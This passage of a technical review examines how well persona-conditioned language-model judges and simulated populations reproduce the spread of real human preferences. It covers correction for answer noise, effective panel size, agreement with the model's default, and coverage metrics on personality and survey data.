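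Even a perfect simulation would not have zero distance from the human panel on every preference pair, because small panels differ by chance. If 70% of a population prefers one answer, two random panels of five people will differ by 22 percentage points on average. A useful baseline is the distance between two halves of the human panel. Occhipinti and colleagues point out that a spread-out prediction tends to score better against spread-out human answers, even if it fits the group no better. They therefore also check whether the model's most likely rating is the one the group chose most often.

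### Removing the noise

All of these measures mix disagreement between profiles with noise within each profile. To separate the two, a researcher asks every judge the same questions again and uses a little algebra.

Suppose one judge chooses answer A with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$, and each chooses independently. They disagree when one picks A and the other picks B, which happens with probability

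$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p + q - 2pq$$

The first judge, asked twice, gives two different answers with probability $2p(1-p)$. For the second judge, the probability is $2q(1-q)$. The average of the two is

$$p(1-p) + q(1-q) = p + q - p^2 - q^2$$

Subtracting this average from the disagreement between the judges leaves

$$p^2 + q^2 - 2pq = (p-q)^2$$

The remainder depends only on how far apart the two judges' preferences are. If one judge chooses A 90% of the time and the other 60%, they disagree with each other 42% of the time. On average, each disagrees with its own repeated answers 33% of the time, so only 9 percentage points, or $0.3^2$, come from the difference in their preferences. With more than two answers, the remainder becomes $\frac{1}{2}\sum_c (p_c - q_c)^2$.

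In the worked example, real raters disagree with one another 48% of the time and simulated users 14% of the time. Suppose that when asked again, real raters change their answer 20% of the time and simulated users 8% of the time. Subtracting these rates leaves a disagreement of 0.28 between real people and 0.06 between simulated profiles, so the simulation reproduces 21% of the real disagreement between people. The raw figures give 29% (0.14 out of 0.48), which is too high because noise accounts for more than half of the disagreement among simulated users but only about 40% among real raters.

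Noise can be large. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 1,000 profiles from respondents to the European Social Survey and had GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions three times for each. Two answers to the same prompt differed 29.5% of the time. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variance that comes from stable differences between profiles, averaged 0.825 and ranged from 0.645 for interest in politics to 0.947. The correlation was high even though answers often changed, probably because many of the changes were small steps on a scale, which count as different answers but add little variance.

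A high intraclass correlation shows only that the model gives each profile much the same answer every time. A model that repeated a stereotype would do this too, so a high correlation is not evidence that the simulated people are realistic.

Suchecki and Florès had no repeated answers from their human respondents, so they assumed a range of rates at which people change their answers. In the example, if the real raters never changed their answers, the simulated panel would reproduce 12.5% of the real disagreement. If they changed them 30% of the time, it would reproduce a third. The two panels would match only if the real raters changed their answers 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random answers.

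Stable totals cannot replace this check. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate users, ran two GPT-6 models three times on the same tasks. The standard deviation of each model's overall pass rate was at most about 2 points on every type of task, but the paper cautions against treating the result on a single task as fixed. If simulated users flipped coins on a thousand preference pairs, their totals would also be similar on every run, even though many of their individual choices would change.

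The algebra assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. People may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make them look less noisy than they are. Leaving days or weeks between the two rounds helps reduce this effect.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model's answers repeatable but discards information. In the case above, where one judge chooses A 90% of the time and the other 60%, both would always choose A, and the difference between them would disappear. A hard label, which is a single recorded choice, loses the probabilities behind that choice. Where a model's probabilities are accessible, a researcher can read $p$ and $q$ directly and calculate $(p-q)^2$ without repeat runs. Occhipinti and colleagues read the probabilities of the five possible ratings in this way, but acknowledge that these may not match the answers the model would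 write.

### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Large simulated panels seem to offer a lot of evidence. But if their members share the same leanings, most of their votes are redundant. Suppose $n$ judges' votes each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' votes have correlation $r$. The variance of the panel's average vote is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)r\big)$$

For independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The panel is therefore as informative as this number of independent judges:

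$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With 500 profiles and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of judges is $500/250.5$, or about two. A researcher who treats the 500 votes as independent will calculate margins of error about 16 times too narrow. Adding profiles barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Across three datasets, the corresponding figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8, so real people also share some of their errors.

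Simulated judges also make correlated errors on preference pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each, on preference pairs with an accepted right answer. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and the three together gave as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

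None of these judges had profiles. A panel of simulated users usually runs on a single model, so its members may well be more closely correlated. A result from Hossain and colleagues gives some support for this. They trained two judges from the same model with different random seeds, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for judges built on different models.

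The effective number measures redundancy, and a redundant panel can still be accurate. On the same 400 preference pairs, the majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten small judges. But ignoring correlation between votes can make evidence look stronger than it is. When Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 preference pairs, a test that treated every vote as independent gave a significant result in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

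An effective number also depends on what the researcher wants the panel to reproduce. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, calculated it in several ways for one panel of 32 models on three language tasks. The panel was worth about two judges when measured by agreement with a single correct label, between 2.3 and 3.8 when measured by how closely its vote shares matched those of human annotators, and between 4.2 and 6.5 when measured by the variety of ways its members departed from the human answers. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) uses a similar term for a different quantity, the number of real respondents that a simulated survey sample can replace.

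Many preference pairs have no correct answer, so there are no errors to correlate. A researcher can instead correlate the judges' choices, after randomising which answer comes first. In the worked example, this correlation is about 0.72 for the simulated users and 0.04 for the real raters, so five simulated users are equivalent to 1.3 independent judges and five real raters to 4.3. This method also treats agreement as redundancy when the judges agree for good reason. If the pairs were answers to a question about the boiling point of water, a good human panel would also be equivalent to about one judge.

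### The minimum to report

A claim that simulated users agree too much, or that a method has fixed the problem, needs at least an unconditioned run, repeated several times, to show whether the simulated users have fallen back on the model's default preferences. It also needs repeat runs of every profile, and of at least some of the real raters, so that researchers can remove the noise. Finally, a human panel of the same size must judge the same preference pairs, because the top answer's share, the effective number of options and the distances all change with the number of judges.

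The fourth is a randomised answer order. Some models tend to choose whichever answer comes first, and repeat runs with the answers in the same order don't reveal this. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found judges with a severe bias of this kind whose agreement with themselves still exceeded 0.95.

Suppose every simulated user always picks the first answer. If they all see the answers in the same order, they agree completely, which looks like shared taste. If each user sees a random order and gets the same order when the question is repeated, users disagree with one another half the time but never with themselves, so the noise correction counts all of that disagreement as real differences between profiles. If the order is randomized again for the repeat, users also disagree with themselves half the time, and the correction gives the right result, which is zero real difference between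 profiles.

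## How often do simulated judges agree with each other and with the model's default?

Simulated judges with different profiles often agree with each other more than people do, but researchers have rarely measured this on pairs of chatbot answers. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as rating search results or labelling abusive messages. Researchers check agreement with the model's default even less often, because that requires running the model again without a profile.

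### 500 profiles choose among eight answers

In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) tested how often simulated users agree on ordinary chat prompts. They collected eight answers to each of 1,000 test prompts from strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, so that few answers would be plainly worse than the rest. They then drew 500 random profiles from PersonaHub, gave each one to a reward model along with the prompt, and recorded which answer scored highest. On close to 90% of the prompts, a single answer scored highest for more than half of the profiles.

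For comparison, the team built 1,000 simulated users without profiles. Each user's score for an answer is a weighted average of ten reward models' scores, with weights drawn at random for that user. Among these users, one answer won a majority on only about half of the prompts. At least five of the eight answers received a vote on roughly 60% of prompts, compared with 30% for users with profiles.

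These figures show that the profiles produced less variety than the mixtures, but not that they produced less variety than people, because nobody collected human choices on these prompts. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes persona prompting as homogeneous "relative to humans". The team compared the mixtures with people on the OpinionQA survey questions, but didn't run the same test on the 500 profiles. The variety among the mixtures also depends on how the team chose to distribute the random weights. If the weights are concentrated, each user follows one of the ten reward models almost exactly, and if they are even, all users converge on the same average.

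Counting the answers that received at least one vote also favours the larger panel. An answer that appeals to one user in a thousand has a 63% chance of getting a vote from 1,000 users, but a 39% chance from 500. The share of prompts with a majority winner depends much less on the number of users, so it is the better comparison.

The reward model may also have given the profiles little weight, since the training data for such models usually don't describe the reader. Zollo and colleagues don't report running this reward model without a profile, so we can't tell whether the winning answer was its default.

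The profiles had some effect, since a reward model gives the same text the same score every time and the votes for different answers must therefore come from differences between the profiles. But when eight good answers have nearly equal scores, any extra text in the prompt could change the winner. Replacing the profiles with 500 unrelated paragraphs would show how much of the variation in votes depends on the people described.

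### Search judges with and without a role

Mohtadi and Mackenzie's team ran each of its six models without a role, so its study of search results provides the most direct evidence on agreement with the default. Two of the five roles were fixed, a general search-quality rater and an evidence checker. For the other three, the team used profiles from PersonaHub and an Nvidia collection. For the query "should teachers notify parents about state testing?", PersonaHub supplied a single parent who campaigns for education reform as a judge close to the question, and a nightclub interior designer as one remote from it.

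Labels stayed closest to the default for Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini. They moved much further from it for the two smallest models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4o's labels also departed from its default, even though it is a large model, mainly on longer and more open-ended queries. Remote judges such as the nightclub designer tended to cause the largest shifts.

Giving a model a role rarely brought its judgments much closer to people's. For each query, the team compared the model's agreement with the official human labels with and without a role. Llama-3.1-8B improved on fewer than one in ten of the 54 short queries, whichever role it played. GPT-4o improved on at most about a quarter of the 86 open-ended queries. Qwen-2.5-72B improved on most of the short queries in seven of the eight role conditions, but its average gain in weighted kappa never exceeded 0.04.

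The official labels represent a standard assessor, and a real nightclub designer might judge documents about school testing differently. A fall in agreement with those labels therefore doesn't prove that the model played its role badly. Finding out would require asking several designers.

The departures also had little practical effect with the stronger models. When a role replaced the standard prompt for the short queries, search systems moved by less than one place on average in Qwen-2.5-72B's ranking and by about five places in Llama-3.1-8B's. The documents may explain part of this stability. GPT-4o had cut each one to a summary of about 80 tokens (around 60 words), and the missing details could be the ones an expert and a layperson would weigh differently.

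Agreement with the default also limits how much two profiles can differ. If one profile matches the default on a share $a$ of items and another on a share $b$, both match it on at least $a + b - 1$ of them, so they agree with each other at least that often. Two profiles that each match the default 90% of the time therefore agree on at least 80% of items. This rule applies to raw agreement. Mohtadi and Mackenzie's team reports weighted kappa, which counts small differences between grades less than large ones, so we can't calculate this minimum for their study.

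### Profiles that state a preference

A profile can also reverse a judge's choice. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had language models compare solutions to programming problems on behalf of four invented users: a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. Each profile included the kind of answer the user liked. In one comparison, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B wrote solutions to 100 problems, and those two models and Qwen3-14B judged them.

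The judges preferred GPT-5.1's answer 3% of the time on behalf of the beginner and 91% of the time on behalf of the advanced developer. They compared the same answers for both users, so their judgments must have differed in at least 88% of cases. The figures did not change when the team ignored whether the code was correct. GPT-5.1 tended to write short solutions and GPT-OSS-20B long, tutor-like ones, so the two models differed on something that the profiles mentioned.

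This is strong evidence that a profile can change a judge's preferences, but the result looks more like the exaggerated camps described earlier than like human disagreement, since any two of these simulated beginners would nearly always agree. No real beginners judged these answers, so the study doesn't show how much they would disagree.

The one-sided descriptions probably explain some of the unanimity. The team also derived a profile from the public videos of an advanced programmer who makes simple tutorials for a wide audience. The judges preferred GPT-5.1's answer 28% of the time when judging for this user, compared with 91% for the invented developer, although the test covered only 25 problems.

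The profiles made less difference to the totals in another comparison. The judges preferred Gemini 3 Pro to the much smaller Gemma 3 4B between 48% and 53% of the time for three of the users and 66% of the time for the advanced developer. Two users who each prefer Gemini half the time could still differ on every problem, so similar totals don't prove that the profiles agreed.

More recent models also respond to preferences stated in a profile. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) simulated people who use a home assistant, some of whom put comfort first while others wanted their devices to run for less time. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the assistant satisfied the comfort-first users' preferences better than the others' in both home tasks. In a clinical screening task, the simulated person's profession was strongly associated with the priority they gave to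 a review. This association could be realistic or stereotyped, and only a comparison with real professionals could show which.

### People and models on the same items

*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated annotators with real ones. The team gave Llama 2 13B a profile of each real annotator and had it label the texts that person's group had labelled. In one group, three Muslims or immigrants and three researchers with a Western background had labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. In the other, eight experts in gender studies had labelled about 4,000 conversations between users and chatbots for abuse, with about three experts per conversation.

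| Krippendorff's alpha | Real annotators | Simulated, temperature 0 | Simulated, temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about Brexit | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Sarumi and colleagues write that the simulated annotators agreed more than the real ones at every temperature, but the agreement they report for the conversations at temperature 0.8 is lower than the agreement among the real annotators. Alpha, the measure of agreement, falls at higher temperatures because each profile's answers become noisier, not because the profiles become more distinct.

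The gap on the tweets is large, but it probably has more than one cause. The real annotators found most of the tweets not hateful, and such unbalanced labels can lower alpha. The sample prompt printed in the paper also asks whether a tweet expresses hate towards Brexit, while the human annotators were looking for hate speech in tweets about Brexit. If the other prompts used the same wording, Llama 2 was answering a different question from the annotators.

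Llama 2 dates from 2023, but newer models show the same pattern in surveys. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region. Two real people chose the same pair of options between 3.7% and 7.6% of the time. Two people simulated by GPT-6 Sol did so 46% to 47% of the time, and two simulated by the older GPT-4.1-mini did so 51% to 93% of the time. GPT-6 Sol's respondents also used about half as many distinct pairs of options as real people did. These were opinion questions, so the figures don't apply to a choice between two chatbot answers, where even random voters would agree half the time.

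The study by Itzhak and colleagues comes closer to chat preferences, because they also had six graduate students judge pairs of coding answers on behalf of the beginner or the advanced developer. The students gave an overall preference and rated seven qualities, such as clarity and tone. Some answers responded to the original programming problems, and others to versions that a model had rewritten in the user's voice, usually with more requests. The table shows how often two judges agreed.

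| Prompts and judgments | Two models | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Original, overall preference | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Original, seven qualities, ties excluded | 83.1% | 78.9% |
| Rewritten, overall preference | 100% | 40.0% |
| Rewritten, seven qualities, ties excluded | 91.7% | 58.0% |

People agreed about as often as models did on the original prompts. The gap between the models' 91.7% agreement and people's 58.0% appears only on the rewritten prompts and is based on about ten items. The team had selected items on which at least two of the three model judges agreed about the winner, which partly guaranteed high agreement between the models. Across all the rewritten prompts, without this selection, the judges agreed on 77% of overall preferences, slightly less than the 79% for the original ones.

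The human figure is just as unreliable, because the students made only 24 pairwise comparisons of overall preference on the rewritten prompts. The published counts suggest that 15 of these concern a single item that all six students saw. The students also found the task exhausting and admitted to skimming the longer answers. Itzhak and colleagues rightly call the results for rewritten prompts inconclusive.

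The judges who agreed in this table were different models, or different students, acting for the same invented user, so even a reliable gap here would not measure agreement between profiles. A test of whether different users disagree would keep the model fixed and change the profile.

### Matching each person is not enough

Developers often check a model judge by asking whether it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human or Synthetic?* for the judge they used to evaluate trained chatbots. Two members of the team and the model GPT-OSS-20B compared the same 50 pairs of answers in each of two tasks. In general helpfulness, the two people agreed with each other on 80% of pairs, and the model agreed with one on 72% and the other on 76%. In summarisation, the two people agreed on 60% of pairs, and the model agreed with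 them on 78% and 66%. With only 50 pairs per task, each figure has a standard error of about six points, so the team's conclusion that the rates are roughly the same is fair.

A judge can pass this test and still be useless as a panel. Suppose a share $m$ of the population prefers answer A, with $m$ at least one half. Two people picked at random agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. A model that always picks A agrees with a random person with probability $m$. The difference is

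$$m - \big(m^2 + (1-m)^2\big) = (1-m)(2m-1)$$

which is never negative. If 70% of people prefer A, two people agree 58% of the time and the model agrees with a person 70% of the time. The model looks more reliable than a human rater because it always sides with the majority. If we now run 500 copies of it, they agree with one another 100% of the time, and the 30% who prefer B disappear.

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), human annotators and two model judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, decided which of two dialogue systems a user would find more satisfying. The two models agreed with each other most often, on 74% of pairs, compared with 59.0% for a person and a model and 47.4% for two people. Both annotators agreed with each other against a model in fewer than 5% of the 175 pairs. If the models had been interchangeable with the annotators, all three agreement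 rates would have been about equal.

Some of that difference comes from ties. Annotators answered "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, while Gemma 4 did so for 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini for 7.4%. People who see no difference but have to choose will probably choose roughly at random, which adds noise to human preference pairs. A model that nearly always picks a winner gives consistent labels even for pairs on which people have no preference.

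Banerjee and colleagues use a single judge to label their training data, so there is no disagreement between judges. Profiles from PersonaHub help a model write the first message of each conversation, which varies what the simulated users ask about, but the judge, Qwen-3-32B, has no profile. It votes 32 times on each pair of answers, with the answers in random order, and the majority choice becomes the label. Every label in the dataset of about 105,000 helpfulness pairs is therefore the model's default choice. On average, 91.9% of the votes on helpfulness and 88.1% on summarisation matched the majority. The remaining votes reflect one judge's inconsistency, so keeping them would not recover the views of people who consistently prefer the other answer.

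Developers have good reasons to accept this. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a synthetic helpfulness pair costs about one cent and a human one about $1.30. In their experiments, spending a few hundred dollars on synthetic pairs produced better chatbots than spending the same amount on human pairs. But they measured quality by how often GPT-OSS-20B preferred a chatbot's answer to a reference answer. They didn't tell GPT-OSS-20B who was asking, so a chatbot that satisfied only the majority would not score lower.

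### What the evidence shows for chat answers

Ryan and colleagues provide the closest comparison of judges with and without profiles on real people's chat preferences, using pairs from PRISM. Their judges were right about as often with demographic details as without them, but we can tell little from accuracy about how many choices the details changed. Two judges that are right 53% and 55% of the time could differ on as few as 2% of pairs or as many as 92%. Ryan and colleagues also kept only pairs on which automated judges had disagreed, which excludes the pairs where the pull of a common default is likely to be strongest.

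None of the judging studies combines different profiles on the same items, the same model without a profile, and several people judging as themselves.

| Study | Profiles judge the same items | Same model without a profile | Several people judge the same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zollo and colleagues | 500 profiles | No | No |
| Mohtadi and Mackenzie's team | Five assessor roles | Yes | No, official labels only |
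| Itzhak and colleagues | Four users | No | Yes, but acting for invented users |
| Sarumi and colleagues | Six or eight annotators | No | Yes |
| Ryan and colleagues | No, each pair has its own user | Yes | No, one PRISM participant per pair |

The evidence that simulated judges agree with each other more than people do comes from hate speech, abuse and opinion surveys. Zollo and colleagues found strong agreement among simulated profiles on chat prompts, but had no people to compare them with. Simulated judges therefore probably agree more than people do on chat answers too, but the size of the difference is unknown. The coding results suggest that it could disappear or reverse between users whose profiles state opposite tastes.

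Only the search study directly measured agreement with the default in a judging task, and it used roles instead of people. Most of the larger models stayed close to their default, but GPT-4o was an exception. The high agreement among Llama 2's annotators and the majorities among Zollo and colleagues' profiles are not evidence of a return to the default, because both groups could have settled on some other answer.

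The overlapping part of Community Alignment would allow a better test because it has a human panel for each prompt. Simulating each annotator several times, with and without their profile, would measure how often simulated judges agree with each other and with the model's default. The human panels would provide an agreement rate for comparison.

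## Does a simulated population cover the range of answers that real people give?

Agreement rates and vote shares describe one question at a time. They don't show which answers came from the same person, so a simulated panel can match a human panel's totals on every question and still consist of simulated people unlike anyone in the real population.

### The same totals from different people

Suppose 100 real people each judge ten preference pairs, each with a short answer and a long one. Half of the people always choose the short answer, and half always choose the long one. A simulated panel of the same size chooses at random every time. Both panels split about 50 to 50 on every pair, so their raw agreement and vote shares look the same. But every real person chooses the same length on all ten pairs, which only one random chooser in 512 would do on average. A developer couldn't learn each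 user's taste from the simulated choices, because they are random.

Repeat questions would expose these random choosers, but not users who make an arbitrary set of choices and then stick to it.

Even a check that looks at several questions together can miss implausible combinations of answers, as Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) showed in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They created artificial respondents without a language model by drawing each answer separately from the frequencies of real people's answers to the World Values Survey, so a respondent could believe in heaven but not in God. On an existing score for how well the correlations between questions match those among real people, these respondents scored 0.994. Two random halves of the real sample scored 0.995 against each other.

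The score misses the problem because it uses only the average answers of demographic groups. If the members of a group randomly swapped their answers to one question, the group's average and the score would stay the same, even though many members would now hold an odd mixture of views.

The alternative is to compare each person's complete set of answers. We can treat each set as a point in a space with one dimension per question, so that similar sets of answers lie close together. The points from a good simulation should lie where the real ones do.

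### The real people in Twin-2K-500

This comparison needs a large group of people who all answered the same questions. Xiao and colleagues used a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Toubia, Gui and colleagues recruited Americans through the crowdworking site Prolific, aiming for a representative mix of age, sex and ethnicity. In early 2025, 2,058 people completed all four rounds of questions, spending about 2.4 hours on average. The 500 questions include personality and reasoning tests, economic games, and decisions about whether to buy 40 products at given prices.

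The last round repeated 88 questions after about two weeks. People's answers matched their earlier ones with an average accuracy of 81.72%, with partial credit for near misses on a scale. But the repeated questions covered purchases and some behavioural economics experiments, not the personality tests, so we don't know how much noise the personality answers contain. Random errors scatter people's answers in every direction, which makes the real population look more varied and harder to imitate.

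Other researchers use the same people to build "digital twins". In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), each twin is a model given one participant's answers to over 500 questions, and the study compares the twin's answers to new questions with that participant's. Xiao and colleagues needed only the answers to the Big Five Inventory, a personality test of 44 statements rated from 1 to 5, to see where real people fall.

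### Coverage, clustering and dimension

Xiao and colleagues built their simulated population from 26 attributes, such as age, country, occupation, political leaning and a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits. They drew 2,000 combinations and removed 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. Eight models, four general-purpose and four that their developers had trained for role-play, then took the personality test as each of the remaining 1,144 people.

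Coverage is the share of real people who have a simulated person close to them. For each real person $h_j$, we find the distance $r_k(h_j)$ to the $k$-th nearest other real person, then check whether any simulated user in the set $G$ is at least that close:

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{j=1}^{N_h}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{dist}(h_j, G) \le r_k(h_j)\big]$$

$N_h$ is the number of real people. The threshold adapts to each person, so someone with unusual answers gets a wider circle than someone with common ones.

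A population can reach many real people and still bunch together. The Hopkins statistic measures bunching by comparing two sets of distances. Researchers pick $m$ simulated users $g_t$ at random and measure how far each is from its nearest neighbour in $G$. They also pick $m$ random locations $z_t$ in the region that the simulated users occupy and measure how far each is from the nearest simulated user:

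$$H = \frac{\sum_t \mathrm{dist}(z_t, G)}{\sum_t \mathrm{dist}(z_t, G) + \sum_t \mathrm{dist}(g_t, G)}$$

If the users are scattered at random, the two kinds of distance are about equal and $H$ is near 0.5. If the users form tight clusters, each is close to another user while most random locations are far from any user, so $H$ approaches 1. If the users are evenly spaced, $H$ moves towards 0.

Coverage can also be high when people vary in too few ways. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a single line that winds past most of the real points and achieves a coverage of 0.89. Local intrinsic dimension detects such cases by measuring how many independent directions people vary in around a given point. Along a line, doubling the distance from one person doubles the number of others within reach. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in $d$ dimensions it multiplies it by $2^d$. The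 estimate at a point $x$ uses the distances $r_1$ to $r_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_\ell}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

In a space with many dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance from it, so the logarithms of the distance ratios are close to zero and the estimated dimension is high. At a dimension of 14.4, the nearer neighbours are typically about 93% as far away as the $k$-th neighbour, compared with 82% at a dimension of 5.

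### What eight models produced

| Population | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Local dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
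| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Seven of the eight models produced populations that cluster more than real people do and vary in at most about half as many directions. CoSER-Llama-8B's population clustered most. Its Hopkins statistic of 0.91 means that a random location was about ten times as far from the nearest simulated user as a simulated user was from its nearest neighbor. For real people, the ratio is about 1.3.

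MiniMax-M2-Her's simulated users came close to only 6% of the real people, so most of their answers fell outside the human range, even though the model looked the most varied on clustering and dimension. Some of its variety is probably noise, because when each simulated user wrote three self-introductions, differences between profiles explained only 17% of the variation in style.

The real people's coverage of 1.00 comes from comparing them with themselves, so it's too high a standard. A second sample from the same population would miss some of the reference group by chance. A reference person counts as missed only if the $k$ nearest people all belong to the reference group. With 2,057 other people in the reference group and 1,144 in the second sample, the probability of this is about $0.64^k$. With $k = 5$, for example, the second sample's coverage would average 0.89, not far above Qwen3-4B's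 0.80.

The choice of profiles probably lowered coverage too. The real people are all American, while the profiles include Indians, Nigerians and others. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, because the whole world would be harder to cover than one country. But even a faithful simulation of a mostly foreign population would place fewer people near the Americans. The profiles' personality levels also come from the sampling procedure rather than from their frequency among real people.

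In one illustration, the team gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the actual Twin-2K-500 participants, and its answers still formed separate clusters. The illustration reduces 44 dimensions to two, which can exaggerate clusters, so it is weaker evidence than a coverage measurement for these matched profiles would be.

Suchecki and Florès provide stronger evidence that the profiles are not the whole explanation. They gave each simulated European the attributes of a real respondent, then measured the dimension of the answers to 15 attitude questions with the participation ratio, which is 1 if all the answers rise and fall together and 15 if they are unrelated. The ratio was 9.67 for the 12,442 real people with complete answers, 5.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. Noise in the human answers inflates the human ratio, because errors on different questions are unrelated.

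### Following the profile too closely

A model can ignore the personality levels in the profiles it is given, or exaggerate them. To check this, Xiao and colleagues measured how well the assigned levels predicted the order of the simulated users' test scores. Five models achieved a rank correlation above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. For these five, the average gap in scores between users with high and low levels of a trait was 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations. Two groups' averages on a five-point scale can differ by at most four points, so a gap of 13.7 standard deviations means that users with the same assigned level had almost identical scores.

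Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with typical differences between groups of real people, which are 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. This standard is too strict, because a group selected for extroversion will naturally differ a lot from one selected for introversion. If we sorted real people into thirds by their score on a trait and the scores followed a bell curve, the gap between the top and bottom thirds would be about 4.1. Qwen3-4B (4.2) and CoSER-Llama-8B (4.1) had gaps of about this size, while the five models that followed their profiles best had gaps about two to three times as large.

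Ignoring the profile didn't bring the population closer to real people either. MiniMax-M2-Her had a correlation of 0.41 and a gap of only 1.1, but it had the worst coverage.

Llama-3.1-8B's simulated users became more alike and followed their profiles less closely after the model was trained further on role-play. The resulting model, CoSER-Llama-8B, was trained on dialogue from literary characters. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16, and the rank correlation with the assigned levels fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

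Coverage also fell in a similar process that started from Qwen3-32B, from 0.64 in the original model to 0.56 in CoSER-Qwen-32B and 0.38 in HER-32B. Xiao's team trained CoSER-Qwen-32B on role-play to approximate an intermediate stage of HER-32B's training, which also included reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the dimension from 4.6 to 6.8, but the added variety moved the population further from real people. Two training processes are too few to show that role-play training always reduces coverage, and other training data might have a different effect.

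How varied a model's answers are on the personality test doesn't predict how varied they will be on other tasks. Xiao and colleagues also had the simulated users judge 131 moral dilemmas, rating from 1 to 5 how strongly they favoured one party over the other. This is the closest of their tasks to choosing between two chatbot answers. CoSER-Llama-8B, whose answers bunched together most on personality, used the widest range of ratings on the dilemmas. Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage on personality, gave the same rating for all 1,144 profiles on each of 17 dilemmas.

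Political leaning explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's moral ratings. In surveys, by contrast, differences between parties were exaggerated, so the form of homogeneity depends on the question. The study didn't have real people rate these dilemmas, so we can't tell which model came closest to the variety of human ratings.

### How far away are the people whom a simulation misses?

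Coverage measures only whether a real person has a close enough simulated counterpart. A simulation therefore scores 0 whether it misses everyone by a little or by a lot. Kumagae and Kaneko use the actual distances. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers. Each difference is a fraction of the scale's length or, if the options have no order, 0 for the same answer and 1 for different answers.

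For each real person, they find the nearest simulated user, then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which shows how badly the simulation serves people whom it represents poorly. They divide this by the same quantity for the real people's nearest real neighbours. The result is the respondent coverage gap (RCG). The off-support ratio (OSR) reverses the search and measures how far simulated users are from the nearest real person:

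$$\mathrm{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{H\to G}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{OSR} = \frac{d^{95}_{G\to H}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}}$$

Suppose the 95th percentile of nearest-neighbour distances is 0.20 between real people, 0.25 from real people to simulated users, and 0.16 from simulated users to real people. The coverage gap is then 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, and the off-support ratio is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. When Kumagae and Kaneko replaced the simulated users with a separate group of real people, both ratios were almost exactly 1.

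When the coverage gap is above 1, the off-support ratio helps to show why. If the ratio is below 1, the simulated users cluster around typical people and leave unusual people without a counterpart. If it is above 1, some simulated users fall outside the human range, combining answers in ways that real people rarely do.

The team tested six models on 100 questions from the American sample of the World Values Survey (WVS) and 100 from the American National Election Studies (ANES), which ask about voting and politics. They formed 730 demographic groups, such as women aged 30 to 39, from the first survey and 603 from the second, and generated 100 simulated users for each group. The models answered one question at a time and saw up to three of the same user's earlier answers.

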